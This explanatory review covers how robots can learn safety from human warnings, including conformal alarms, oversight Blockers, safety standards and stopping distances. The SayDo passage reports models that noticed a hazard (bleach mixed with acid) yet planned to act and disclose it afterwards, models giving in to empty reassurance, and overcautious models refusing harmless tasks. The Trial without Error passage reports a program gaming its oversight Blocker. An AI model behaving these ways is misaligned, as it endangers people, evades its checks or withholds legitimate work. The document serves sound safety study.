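A robot that asks questions depends less on people happening to react. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) describes a robot that chooses which situations to ask about and what form the answer should take. In the main experiment, it could ask people to approve an action, choose the safer of two actions, correct an action, or demonstrate a safe one. It learns a penalty for each action of 0 for no damage, 5 for mild damage or 10 for severe damage.

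The system groups similar situations together and asks more questions about groups where people's answers have contradicted its predictions. It chooses the form of each question based on how informative the answer is likely to be, how likely the person is to answer, and how much effort answering takes. It also gives some preference to forms it has rarely used. It doesn't count a failure to answer as approval.

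Thirty people used the system to teach a real arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting objects such as a glass vase. They answered on a screen or moved the arm by hand. Some of these collisions could have broken glass, but people judged most of the robot's actions from simulated clips, and no one had to react to a sudden danger. The average penalties after training were:

| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty |
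|---|---|
| Chose both the situation and the form | 3.83 |
| An earlier method that also chose the form | 5.00 |
| Chose the situation but always asked for a demonstration | 10.50 |
| Chose the form but picked situations at random | 11.55 |

Choosing good situations and varying the form of the question both clearly helped. The new method's advantage over the earlier one is less certain, because it is about as large as the standard error of the new method's average (1.21).

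A household robot could use this approach in the evening, when nobody is in a hurry, by showing the adult two routes past the laptop and asking which is safer. But the method assumes that people answer accurately, and the researchers say that learning from biased answers remains an open problem. The method also needs many answers. The simulated robots had budgets of at least 400 queries.

### Do new corrections erase old ones?

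When engineers retrain a neural network on new examples, it can lose skills because many skills depend on the same parameters. Adjusting them to keep coffee away from laptops might also change how the robot hands someone a knife. A constraint stored separately, like the forbidden areas described earlier, avoids this problem because adding it doesn't change the network's parameters.

OLAF mixes the corrected recordings with the original demonstrations, a common precaution, so that the policy keeps training on what it had already learned. But Liu and colleagues tested each policy only on the task they had corrected, so their results don't show whether a robot that got better at using the coffee machine got worse at anything else.

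FLEX provides more direct evidence. In its experiment, a simulated arm received five corrections in a row, each with different objects on the table, and was tested on all five scenes after each correction. FLEX usually learned the right reward function after one or two corrections and continued to do well on every scene. The competing methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected irrelevant features.

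This result concerns the robot's reward function, not its physical skills. FLEX plans each movement from the current reward function, so it has no trained policy that could lose the ability to grip a cup. Each series of corrections dealt with only one job, such as carrying coffee, so the researchers did not test whether later corrections about candles would undo what the robot had learned about coffee.

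Some forgetting is also useful. In the coffee series, the simulated user begins by mistakenly telling the robot to go near a bowl, and FLEX has to drop this preference later. FLEX uses a language model to check whether each feature is still needed, based on the task, the earlier corrections and the latest one. This could be dangerous if the robot started with a feature for its distance from children but the family had only ever complained about laptops, because the model might remove the feature as irrelevant. Nobody has tested this case, but the risk is a reason to keep the most important limits out of the list that corrections can edit.

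### The missing experiment

No known study covers the whole process, from bystanders' spontaneous reactions to a dangerous robot through to the robot behaving more safely on a later occasion. The closest studies each leave out a different part.

Some of the oldest work has a similar aim. Infants judge unfamiliar things partly by looking at an adult's reaction, which psychologists call social referencing. In *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing*, Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal gave a humanlike robot a version of this ability. The robot imitated facial expressions, attended to the same object as the person, and remembered emotional reactions.

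In *Using Emotional Interactions for Visual Navigation Task Learning*, a mobile robot learned to avoid a place in a real room after associating it with an experimenter's angry face. It learned this very quickly. The robot could also learn to reach a goal by treating the expressions as judgements of its own behaviour, but this took longer. However, the experimenter used the expressions to teach the robot, and the study did not involve an unsafe event.

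Newer systems are also limited. The arm in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* detected spontaneous reactions and repaired its errors, but it didn't learn to avoid those errors. EMPATHIC learned from spontaneous reactions, but only to mistakes that cost people money. McDuff and Kapoor used involuntary signs of stress, but from drivers in a simulator.

The full experiment looks possible without putting anyone at risk. Most people moved away when Morales Garza's robot threw a foam potato or swung a cereal box near them. Researchers could let a robot learn from those movements, then measure how close it throws or swings things to new people. They could also leave the room and watch by camera to see whether the robot is as careful when nobody is there to react.

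## How much safety can a few warnings teach?

A robot would get few frightened reactions to learn from, even if it could learn from a single one. If a home robot works two hours a day and causes one unsafe event every 60 hours, it takes nine months to cause nine such events and more than eight years to cause 99, which is longer than any family would keep it.

A robot can learn something from a few warnings, and statistics can show how much. The studies below collected warnings through buttons, keyboards and labels, which are much clearer than a gasp or an outstretched arm. They covered robot errors, simulated crashes and video games, but none involved a robot that was about to hurt someone.

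### From stops to an alarm

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) build an alarm from the moments when a person stopped a robot. The person watches the robot's runs, usually in simulation, and ends any that look unsafe. The system stores the robot's state at each stop, which for a drone means its position, tilt and velocity. The system does not need the person's reason for stopping a run.

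During later runs, a nearest-neighbour classifier measures the distance between the robot's current state and the most similar stored state. The system raises an alarm if that distance is at or below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to keep the error rate on new cases below a chosen level.

Suppose the adult has stopped the coffee robot nine times, and each time the robot recorded only how far the mug was from the laptop. The largest of these distances was 60 cm, so the robot now raises an alarm whenever the mug comes within 60 cm of the laptop.

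The alarm will miss a tenth unsafe run only if the mug is still more than 60 cm away when the adult would stop it, which would make the tenth distance the largest of the ten. If all ten runs are of the same kind, each is equally likely to have the largest distance, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. This holds however widely the distances vary.

The argument works for any number of unsafe runs, N. If the threshold is the kth smallest distance, then:

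Pr(alarm, if the run is unsafe) ≥ k / (N + 1)

To keep the miss rate at or below a chosen level ε, the designer rounds (N + 1)(1 − ε) up to a whole number and uses that as k. With 30 unsafe runs and a maximum miss rate of 10%, 31 × 0.9 = 27.9, so k is 28 and the threshold is the 28th smallest distance.

Feldman and colleagues replace the distance to the laptop with the distance to the nearest earlier stop. For each stored state, they find the distance to the nearest other one, and they use the kth smallest of these distances as the threshold. They prove that the guarantee still holds even though the same stops are used both as examples of danger and to set the threshold. Many other methods have to set aside some examples for the threshold, which is a serious loss when there are only 25.

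The guarantee holds for any way of measuring distance, but a poor choice produces many false alarms. The researchers reduced these by also storing states from safe runs and subtracting the distance to the nearest of those. The guarantee covers an alarm at any point up to the moment when the person would have stopped the robot, so the alarm may come no earlier than a shout would have, which is a limitation when hot coffee is involved.

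### Why nine unsafe runs are too few

With nine unsafe runs, the highest threshold available is the largest of the nine distances, which gives a miss rate of 10%. For a miss rate of 5%, the formula requires the tenth smallest distance, but there are only nine.

The robot could reach 5% by raising alarms at random. If it tossed a coin before each run and always raised an alarm on heads, it would miss half as many unsafe runs, but it would also raise a false alarm in at least half of the safe ones.

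In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove that any alarm that works by ranking danger scores, with T unsafe examples and a guaranteed miss rate of ε, has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine examples, this lower bound is 50% for a 5% miss rate and 90% for a 1% miss rate. To keep false alarms low in practice, they recommend about 50% more examples than the number at which the bound reaches zero, or roughly 30 for a 5% miss rate.

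The 10% figure is also only an average over all the sets of nine runs that the robot might have experienced. The adult may by chance have stopped it in nine very similar situations. In the laptop example, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that the true miss rate is above 20%. Anyone who wants to be 95% confident about one particular threshold needs about three times as many unsafe runs, even if the robot uses the largest recorded distance:

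| Target miss rate | Unsafe runs needed on average | Unsafe runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The right standard depends on who relies on the alarm. Luo and colleagues tested their method on a warning system for drivers and on robotic grasping. They argue that an average guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring to the owner of a large fleet, because many alarms could fail together. A manufacturer that used one threshold in thousands of homes would face the same risk as the fleet owner.

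### Drones that learned from stops

Feldman and colleagues first simulated a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, in a room with obstacles that its planner had no information about. The drone crashed in 52% of runs. The simulator ended a run when the drone collided with something, so this test did not depend on anyone's judgement. The researchers built the alarm from 25 crashes and repeated this 20 times with new data. On average, the share of runs that crashed without an alarm stayed within the guaranteed limit.

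A person supplied the labels in the next test, in which a simulated drone used a camera to steer through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The team built alarms from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, then tested them on the rest. The alarms' average miss rate again stayed below the chosen level. Missing the gate was a robot error that endangered nobody.

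The researchers then used the alarm to change how a drone flew. One of them reviewed 100 simulated flights around a table, a ladder and a gate, and flagged 52 as unsafe, for example because the drone flew through the ladder. The team wanted no more than 5% of flights to be unsafe after the change. Since 52% had been unsafe before, they set the miss rate at 0.05 / 0.52, or about 9.6%. This calculation assumes that the drone always recovers safely after an alarm.

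A real drone then made 30 flights over six routes. It flew higher above the table and went around the ladder. Its danger score occasionally rose above the limit, possibly because the real drone did not move exactly like the simulated one. The results show that stops in a simulator can change a real robot's behaviour, but the researchers do not report what share of the flights a person would have judged unsafe.

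### Learning changes which accidents happen

The guarantee depends on future unsafe runs resembling past ones, which becomes less likely when the robot learns from its stops. If the coffee robot always keeps the mug more than 60 cm from the laptop, it may have fewer accidents, but the alarm will miss all of them because they will happen outside the area that triggers it.

Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this problem in simulation. They gave the drone 25 crashes to learn from and compared several ways of using them, with 50 runs each:

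| How the drone used the crashes | Runs that ended in a crash |
|---|---|
| Did not use them | 52% |
| Treated the alarm region as forbidden | 32% |
| Paid a penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| Minimised a learned estimate of risk | 50% |
| Flew as before until an alarm, then steered towards an earlier safe flight | 14% |

When the drone was barred from the alarm region, the remaining crashes clustered at the corners of the obstacles, which the region did not cover. The last method worked best partly because the drone flew as it had during data collection until the alarm sounded, so the alarm remained valid. This method needs earlier safe flights close enough for the drone to rejoin. A coffee robot would likewise need a known safe route nearby.

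The researchers also calculate how much a change in the robot's accidents can weaken the guarantee. Let d be the largest difference between the old and new probability of any kind of error. The miss rate can then rise to at most:

ε + [N / (N + 1)] × (2d − d²)

With 25 stops, a target of 5% and d = 0.1, the limit is about 23%. In a simulated test, the team trained the alarm only on drones that started on one side of the room. The alarm's miss rate rose sharply as more drones started on the other side and hit different obstacles. When a quarter of the training runs came from that other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever share of drones started there. A few examples of each type of accident may therefore be more useful than many examples of one type.

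People can also change their behaviour in response to the robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a robot that becomes more cautious changes how others around it act, which makes the data used to calibrate its controller less reliable. At home, a child might walk closer to a robot that has started to keep its distance.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a margin to the old threshold to allow for the difference between the old and new policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights past examples to reflect the robot's changed behaviour, but reweighting cannot supply examples of a type of accident that nobody has seen yet.

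### A robot that pauses when it sees something new

Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *ILeSiA*, take a different approach to unfamiliar situations and treat them as risky until a person says otherwise. Their robot arm has a camera near its gripper. A supervisor moves the arm through a task once, then watches it repeat the task and halts it if something is wrong, using a keyboard or buttons on the robot. The system learns from the supervisor's labels in three steps:

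1. A neural network compresses each camera image to 12 numbers. The system adds another number for how far the task has progressed, because an open door may be wrong at the beginning and right at the end.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, compares these numbers with earlier images that the supervisor labelled safe or risky. It produces a predicted risk, μ, and an uncertainty, σ.
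3. The system adds μ and σ and limits the total to between 0 and 1. If the result is above 0.5, the arm pauses and the supervisor confirms or rejects the fault. The answer becomes a new training example.

In an example with invented numbers, a familiar safe image might have a predicted risk of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so the arm continues. An image of an unfamiliar hand might have a predicted risk of only 0.1 but an uncertainty of 0.7, so the arm pauses.

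The researchers tested three tasks on an electronics board. The known faults included a missing peg and a door that had failed to open, which are robot errors. The new faults were cables or a person's hand in the camera's view. A hand near a moving arm could be in danger, but the researchers staged these scenes to test recognition. The table compares ILeSiA's accuracy with that of an ordinary neural network trained on the same labels:

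| Task | Known faults, ILeSiA | Known faults, ordinary network | New faults, ILeSiA | New faults, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 91.8% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 39.5% |
| Opening a door | 99.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 28.2% |
| Placing a peg | 94.6% | 93.9% | 73.9% | 52.1% |

The two systems performed similarly on known faults in the peg tasks, but ILeSiA was far better on new ones. It also needed few examples. With one training video of the peg-picking task, it recognised hands as unfamiliar but missed the known faults. With four videos, it flagged nearly every fault and was 92% accurate overall. Most of its remaining mistakes in tests of known faults were false alarms, raised when a harmless run looked different from the training videos.

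These results may not carry over to a home. The arm repeated fixed movements under laboratory lighting, so the camera images were almost the same each time. In a home, a new tablecloth or a visitor's coat could look as unfamiliar as a hand, and the robot would have to ask about each one. ILeSiA also does not guarantee a limit on how often it misses a risk, and about a quarter of its answers on new faults in the peg-placing task were wrong.

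### Trial without Error

Training software to copy a person's interventions is an older idea. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked in *Trial without Error* whether a program could learn by trial and error without a single catastrophic mistake. They used Atari games and chose an outcome in each to count as a catastrophe, so there was no real danger.

One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training.

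The method worked when catastrophes were simple. In Pong, the program had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. With the Blocker, the programs caused no catastrophes in either game, compared with more than 10,000 in each without oversight. The Pong Blocker also stopped other programs, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden area.

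Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but a well-timed death let the program replay that level and score more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the program learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker did not flag this unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose until it was almost as high as it had been without oversight.

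The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate twentyfold, to 0.0001 per frame. The rate without oversight was 0.005. Human mistakes in the labels had made a large difference, even though the overseers were researchers watching a slowed-down game.

The team also tried removing the Blocker and relying on large penalties alone. The program never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. It apparently lost what it had learned about catastrophes once it stopped experiencing them. A robot that has learned to avoid the laptop may similarly need a separate check that stays in place.

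The greatest obstacle was labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs as:

time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds to check each decision, and the untrained program attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 decisions, so collecting 120 examples took only about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one in about 100,000 decisions, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. A person therefore has to watch a safer robot for longer to find the mistakes it still makes.

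Researchers have since tried to shift more of this work to software. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to interrupt a robot, what to do instead and when to return control, with a person as backup.

### What speech and gesture would do to the guarantees

A button press is unambiguous and has an exact time. Microphones and cameras produce false alarms, and these would enter the robot's list of unsafe states. If the robot mistakes a shriek at the television for a warning when the mug is two metres from the laptop, its largest recorded distance rises from 60 cm to two metres, and it will then raise an alarm over much of the room.

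This error makes the robot too cautious, which is consistent with a more general result. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies conformal methods whose reference examples include some that do not belong. It proves that, under realistic conditions, the error rate the method controls stays below its target. For the coffee robot, that would mean fewer misses and more false alarms. The paper also proposes checking only the most suspicious examples by hand, so a family could review the two-metre warning and delete it. However, the proof assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the system, and it does not directly cover an alarm like the one for the drones.

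Missed warnings are more serious because the guarantee covers only the dangers people react to. If people react to 80% of unsafe events, and the alarm catches 90% of those, the robot may catch only 72% of all unsafe events. Its calculated miss rate would still be 10%, because the calculation leaves out the events people didn't react to.

When a person reacts late, the robot stores the wrong state, because the mug has already moved by the time the person shouts. The alarm could then match the person's shouts very accurately and still come too late. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps before the failure as the unsafe one, but this requires a good estimate of the reaction delay.

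Several shouts may also amount to only one example. If the adult calls out nine times in one evening because the robot keeps approaching the same laptop, the robot learns little about what will happen near the child or the rug. The calculation treats the shouts as nine separate pieces of evidence, so it would overestimate what the robot knows.

People in the same home may also disagree about what is unsafe. For two people, Feldman and colleagues propose building a separate alarm from each person's stops and checking whether it also catches the other person's. If both alarms do, the robot can combine the data. If not, it can keep both alarms and respond to either, which satisfies the more nervous person but causes more interruptions.

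*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning from people who give feedback only some of the time. The method adjusts its estimate of the robot's uncertainty after each response, with larger adjustments when responses are rare. If a person responds one time in ten, each response can count ten times as much. The researchers tested the method on a robot arm whose teacher switched from wiping in a straight line to wiping in a zigzag. The task involved no danger. The arm asked for more help after the change and learned the new motion faster than with an earlier method.

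In a home, nobody knows how often people will respond, and the rate may fall as they get used to the robot. The guarantee also applies to the average over a very long period. Zhao and colleagues point out that real robots operate for a limited time, so a robot could make many of its mistakes early and still satisfy the guarantee.

### What a clean record proves

A family might prefer the simpler test of counting how many trips the robot makes without an accident. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a rule for interpreting such records. If no accident happens in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/n. The rule works well for n above 30.

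If each trip has an accident with probability p, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest accident rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. For small p, that rate is very close to 3/n.

| Trips without an accident | Accident rate could still be | Time needed at ten trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
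| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 years |

Thirty perfect flights by the real drone would therefore not have ruled out an accident rate of about 10%. After ten months of perfect coffee deliveries, the robot's true accident rate could still be one every 100 days. Only trips that somebody checked can be counted.

A manufacturer could collect 30,000 trips in three days from 1,000 homes. But the result would describe the average home, and a home with a toddler and a low table may be much more dangerous than average.

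The rule also assumes that the robot stays the same. Each time a warning changes the robot's behaviour, its earlier trips become weaker evidence about how it will behave next. A robot that learns something new every month makes only about 300 trips before it changes again, so its owners could never show from those trips alone that its accident rate is much below 1%.

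## Can learning from warnings replace built-in safeguards?

A home robot that keeps learning never builds up a long accident record, so its owners need some protection that does not depend on what it has learned. Factories use stop functions, which halt a machine when someone presses a button or a sensor detects a person too close. Working most of the time is not enough for a stop function, so a robot that stops when people shout may not offer the same protection, even if it needs no extra equipment.

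### What engineers require of a stop function

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. The 2025 revision took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, which deals with the robot itself, covers emergency stops, which people trigger, and protective stops, which safeguards such as sensors trigger. It addresses how well these functions must perform, how the robot detects faults in them, and how to limit its stopping time and distance, with an annex on measuring both.

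Engineers have to know how often a stop function will fail. ISO 10218 refers to ISO 13849-1, a standard for control systems that grades safety functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At level d, the second highest of five, that probability must be less than one in a million.

Suppose the coffee robot causes one unsafe event every 60 hours, and its software misses one in ten of the shouts that follow. It then fails to respond once every 600 hours, about 1,700 times as often as level d allows. The comparison is rough because the standard counts equipment faults, not misunderstandings of speech. To match level d, the software could miss only one shout in about 16,700. By the counting rule for learned alarms, a guarantee that strict requires about 16,700 recorded unsafe events. To supply them, a thousand families using the robot for two hours a day would have to experience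 unsafe events for 16 months.

Engineers also have to know the longest time a stop can take, not just the average. But people's reaction times have no upper limit, as the slowest customers of the coffee robot in the hallway showed.

Finally, the stop has to work when the rest of the robot fails. If one computer runs both the policy and the shout detector, a single crash could disable the detector while the arm keeps moving. Newly trained parameters also need validation before anyone releases them to robots, as Gao and colleagues point out, and a robot that retrained its detector at home between deliveries would skip that check.

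Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, even a button that meets all these requirements can supplement other safeguards but not replace them. A shout is less reliable than a button, so it would be odd to give it a larger role.

### The state of the rules for homes and humanoids

The robot safety standard ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult, so it doesn't apply to a robot in a living room. The 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated earlier rules for people and robots sharing a space, but it still excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach.

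A different standard, ISO 13482 from 2014, covers home robots. The final draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, takes account of physical contact between people and robots. The draft was still awaiting approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

Robots that balance on two legs need their own safety rules. Engineers can make a fixed arm safe by cutting the power to its motors and applying its brakes, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on a nearby child. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a committee draft, covers such machines, but only in workplaces. Work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting.

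China is writing its own standards for humanoid robots. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that regulators recently approved six, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government draft that calls for at least 100 by 2028, including standards on safety and ethics.

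The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer that used a self-updating shout detector as a safety function would therefore have to convince an outside assessor that it worked.

### Nine seconds at one metre per second

When people built a bench with a robot arm that monitored their reactions, the arm took an average of nine seconds to detect a problem. With the same delay, a robot moving at one metre per second, a slow walking pace, would travel nine metres, more than the length of many living rooms, before it started to brake.

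The total distance is the speed v multiplied by the delay t, plus the braking distance:

distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

With braking of 1 m/s², as in the earlier example, the robot needs half a metre to brake. The table compares several ways of triggering the stop. The delays are assumptions, except for the last one and part of the delay for the shout:

| What triggers the stop | Delay before braking | Distance travelled |
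|---|---|---|
| Proximity sensor | 0.1 s | 0.6 m |
| Stop button under somebody's hand | 0.6 s | 1.1 m |
| Prompt shout | 2.75 s | 3.25 m |
| Stop button three seconds' walk away | 3.6 s | 4.1 m |
| Reaction detected as slowly as in the bench test | 9 s | 9.5 m |

For the shout, the person takes 0.75 seconds to react and the robot takes two seconds to recognise the word, about as long as the robot dog Spot took with voice commands. A shout is therefore faster than a button on the other side of the room, which helps in a home, where nobody stands by with a hand over the button. The figure for the button within reach is optimistic, since the operator in the dance studio pressed hers about two seconds after the arm turned towards the dancer.

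If the child is also walking towards the robot at one metre per second, the gap between them closes by an extra metre for every second of delay and braking. To avoid a collision, they must start at least 1.7 metres apart with the proximity sensor and seven metres apart with the prompt shout. ISO 10218 includes a safeguard for this situation called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot keeps checking its distance from people and slows or stops as they approach.

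*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a commercial robot that works in a similar way. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, uses sensors to detect people and moves out of their way, stops or drops to its knees. Kneeling solves part of the balance problem because a robot on its knees cannot fall far. The evidence comes from the company's statements and a promotional video, which do not show how often the system fails.

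Proximity sensors have blind spots. A sensor that detects people would not react to the laptop, and one mounted on the robot cannot detect a baby behind the sofa. An adult sitting on the sofa might see both. The adult's warning may be most useful as a complement to a built-in speed limit, which gives the warning a better chance of arriving in time. For a prompt shout to stop the robot within one metre, the robot would have to be moving at no more than about 0.34 m/s.

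### Models that notice a hazard and carry on

A robot that foresees a hazard doesn't have to wait for someone to react. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether current AI models avoid such hazards when they control a robot. Each of its eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen, combined an innocent instruction with a danger it did not mention. In one, the robot had to take a knife off a chopping board, but the only free surface was a child's toy box. All of the unsafe events were imaginary or simulated.

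Alt gave six models the same tasks in six settings. In the simplest, the model answered a written question about what a robot should do. In the most realistic, it received camera images and controlled a simulated arm one action at a time. Whenever a model refused the dangerous task, a scripted operator tried up to three times to get it to comply.

Across all six models, the share of episodes that ended in the dangerous action rose from 14% in the written version to 47% with the simulated arm. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase:

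| Model | Dangerous action in the written version | Dangerous action with the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The other three models showed no such rise. Claude Fable 5.2 took the dangerous action in 11–31% of episodes, depending on the setting, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did so in 10% or fewer. The setting made a large difference in the knife task, where models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer, but in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot step by step.

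In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had identified the hazard before it acted. In one, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid would produce chlorine gas, but it planned to pour anyway and "then mention in the final report" what had happened. A bystander's shout of "that's bleach!" would have given the model no new information. It might still have helped by giving the model a reason to put safety ahead of the instruction, but Alt did not test this.

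Alt did test pressure in the other direction. When a model refused, the operator first replied with a reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard, for example that the fridge was fine and the item only had to stay cold until morning. After first refusing, models gave in during 10% of written episodes and 22% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step, usually at that first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 took the dangerous action on the original instruction alone in only 2 of 220 robot-control episodes, but took it in another 54 after the operator insisted. The GPT models never gave in.

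A robot that responds readily to people's voices could become less safe if a parent in a hurry tells it to keep going. Alt suggests that robots need rules about who may override a refusal and what that person must say, such as a statement naming the specific hazard. "It's fine, keep going" would not be enough, while "I know the mug is over the laptop, the laptop is broken anyway" might be.

The most careful models were also the least useful. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left 20% and 28% of harmless robot-control tasks unfinished, though technical failures explain part of this. When the scene contained a safe way to do a dangerous job, they declined or asked a question 84% of the time. The benchmark has only eleven tasks and one simulated arm, so the differences between models are uncertain.

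### Checking a movement before making it

If a model can notice a hazard and still act, a separate system could make the final decision. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, built one for robot arms. It works in four steps:

1. The robot's policy proposes a short sequence of 16 movement commands.
2. The part of the policy that predicts video generates a rough image of what the movements would lead to.
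3. A small, separately trained network called Safe-Guard examines this image, the current camera views, the arm's position and the commands. It produces a risk score in 32 milliseconds.
4. If the risk is low, the robot moves. If not, it backs away a little and the policy proposes something else. In simulation, three rejections in a row stop the robot.

To train Safe-Guard, the researchers altered safe movements so that some would go wrong, carried them out in simulators and on a real robot arm, and recorded what happened. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, 7,392 of them risky. Many showed robot errors such as collisions and dropped objects, while others showed unsafe events, such as a knife moving towards a simulated hand.

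The researchers then compared Safe-Guard with general AI models on 300 proposed movements. Each model's score was the average of the share of hazards it detected and the share of safe movements it accepted, so guessing would score 50%. Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, GPT-6 Astra 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%. The general models were not given any training examples or the generated images. With more information and one example of each type of hazard, the best of them reached 81.0%.

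Safe-Guard also made robots behave more safely. In 400 simulated trials, it cut the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. On a real robot arm, it cut the number of runs with a staged hazard from 43 to 6 out of 60, and it raised three false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles. None of these trials put a person at risk.

It also rejected about 5% of safe movements in simulation. At roughly one proposal per second, a robot would retreat needlessly about every 20 seconds. But each retreat causes only a brief pause, and the robots completed about as many tasks as before.

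A check like this could make human warnings much less important for preventing collisions and dropped objects, because it happens before the robot moves, while a shout comes after the movement has begun. It was weaker on unfamiliar tasks, where it cut hazardous trials only from 29.8% to 17.3%. It also predicts only about a second ahead. If the robot puts a hot pan near the edge of a table, the check may approve the movement because nothing falls within that second, but an adult who knows that the child likes to pull on the tablecloth would object.

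### When a police officer signals to a driverless car

Driverless cars already have to respond to warnings from strangers. Traffic law requires drivers to obey a police officer directing traffic, even if the officer stops them at a green light, and driverless cars have to do the same. Their task is in some ways easier than a household robot's, because officers and road workers wear uniforms, use standard gestures and direct their signals at traffic.

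In 2022, the driverless car company Waymo described software that locates key points on a person's body, such as shoulders and elbows, to help interpret posture and gestures. California requires ways to communicate besides gestures. Under Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, emergency officials must be able to speak to a remote human operator through the car. They can also send the company an electronic message marking an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

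Cars still make mistakes with these signals. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, but a car that enters a closed work zone could easily hit a worker.

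Waymo's own analysis, cited in the same article, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. A robot can therefore have a good overall safety record and still misread people's signals. Most of a car's safety comes from constantly keeping its distance from everything around it. It needs an officer's signals only occasionally, when the usual rules of the road do not apply, and it has had far less practice with them.

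Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026. People at the company made that decision for the whole fleet, so no car had to learn it. But routine updates can spread automatically. Waymo wrote in 2020 that a car that finds a road different from its map can share the change with the rest of the fleet.

A manufacturer of home robots could use both approaches. If many families shouted when their robots carried hot drinks past children, the manufacturer could disable that behaviour in all its robots the same day and send out a tested fix later. Sharing individual warnings automatically would be riskier, because one mistaken or malicious warning could change thousands of robots. Lessons specific to one household, such as which rug is precious, should also not be shared.

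### An extra layer or a burden on bystanders

The best argument for learning from warnings is that people notice hazards that designers didn't foresee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that built-in safeguards prevent an accident in 95 of 100 dangerous situations and warnings prevent an accident in 40 of them. A robot with only the safeguards would have five accidents. If the two fail independently, adding warnings would reduce that to three, but replacing the safeguards with warnings would raise it to 60.

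A robot can be designed so that warnings add protection but never remove it. A shout could stop the robot or create a new limit, but it could not switch off a sensor or raise the top speed. Most mistakes in recognising warnings would then make the robot less useful rather than less safe, provided that it can stop without creating a new hazard, such as spilling coffee it is carrying.

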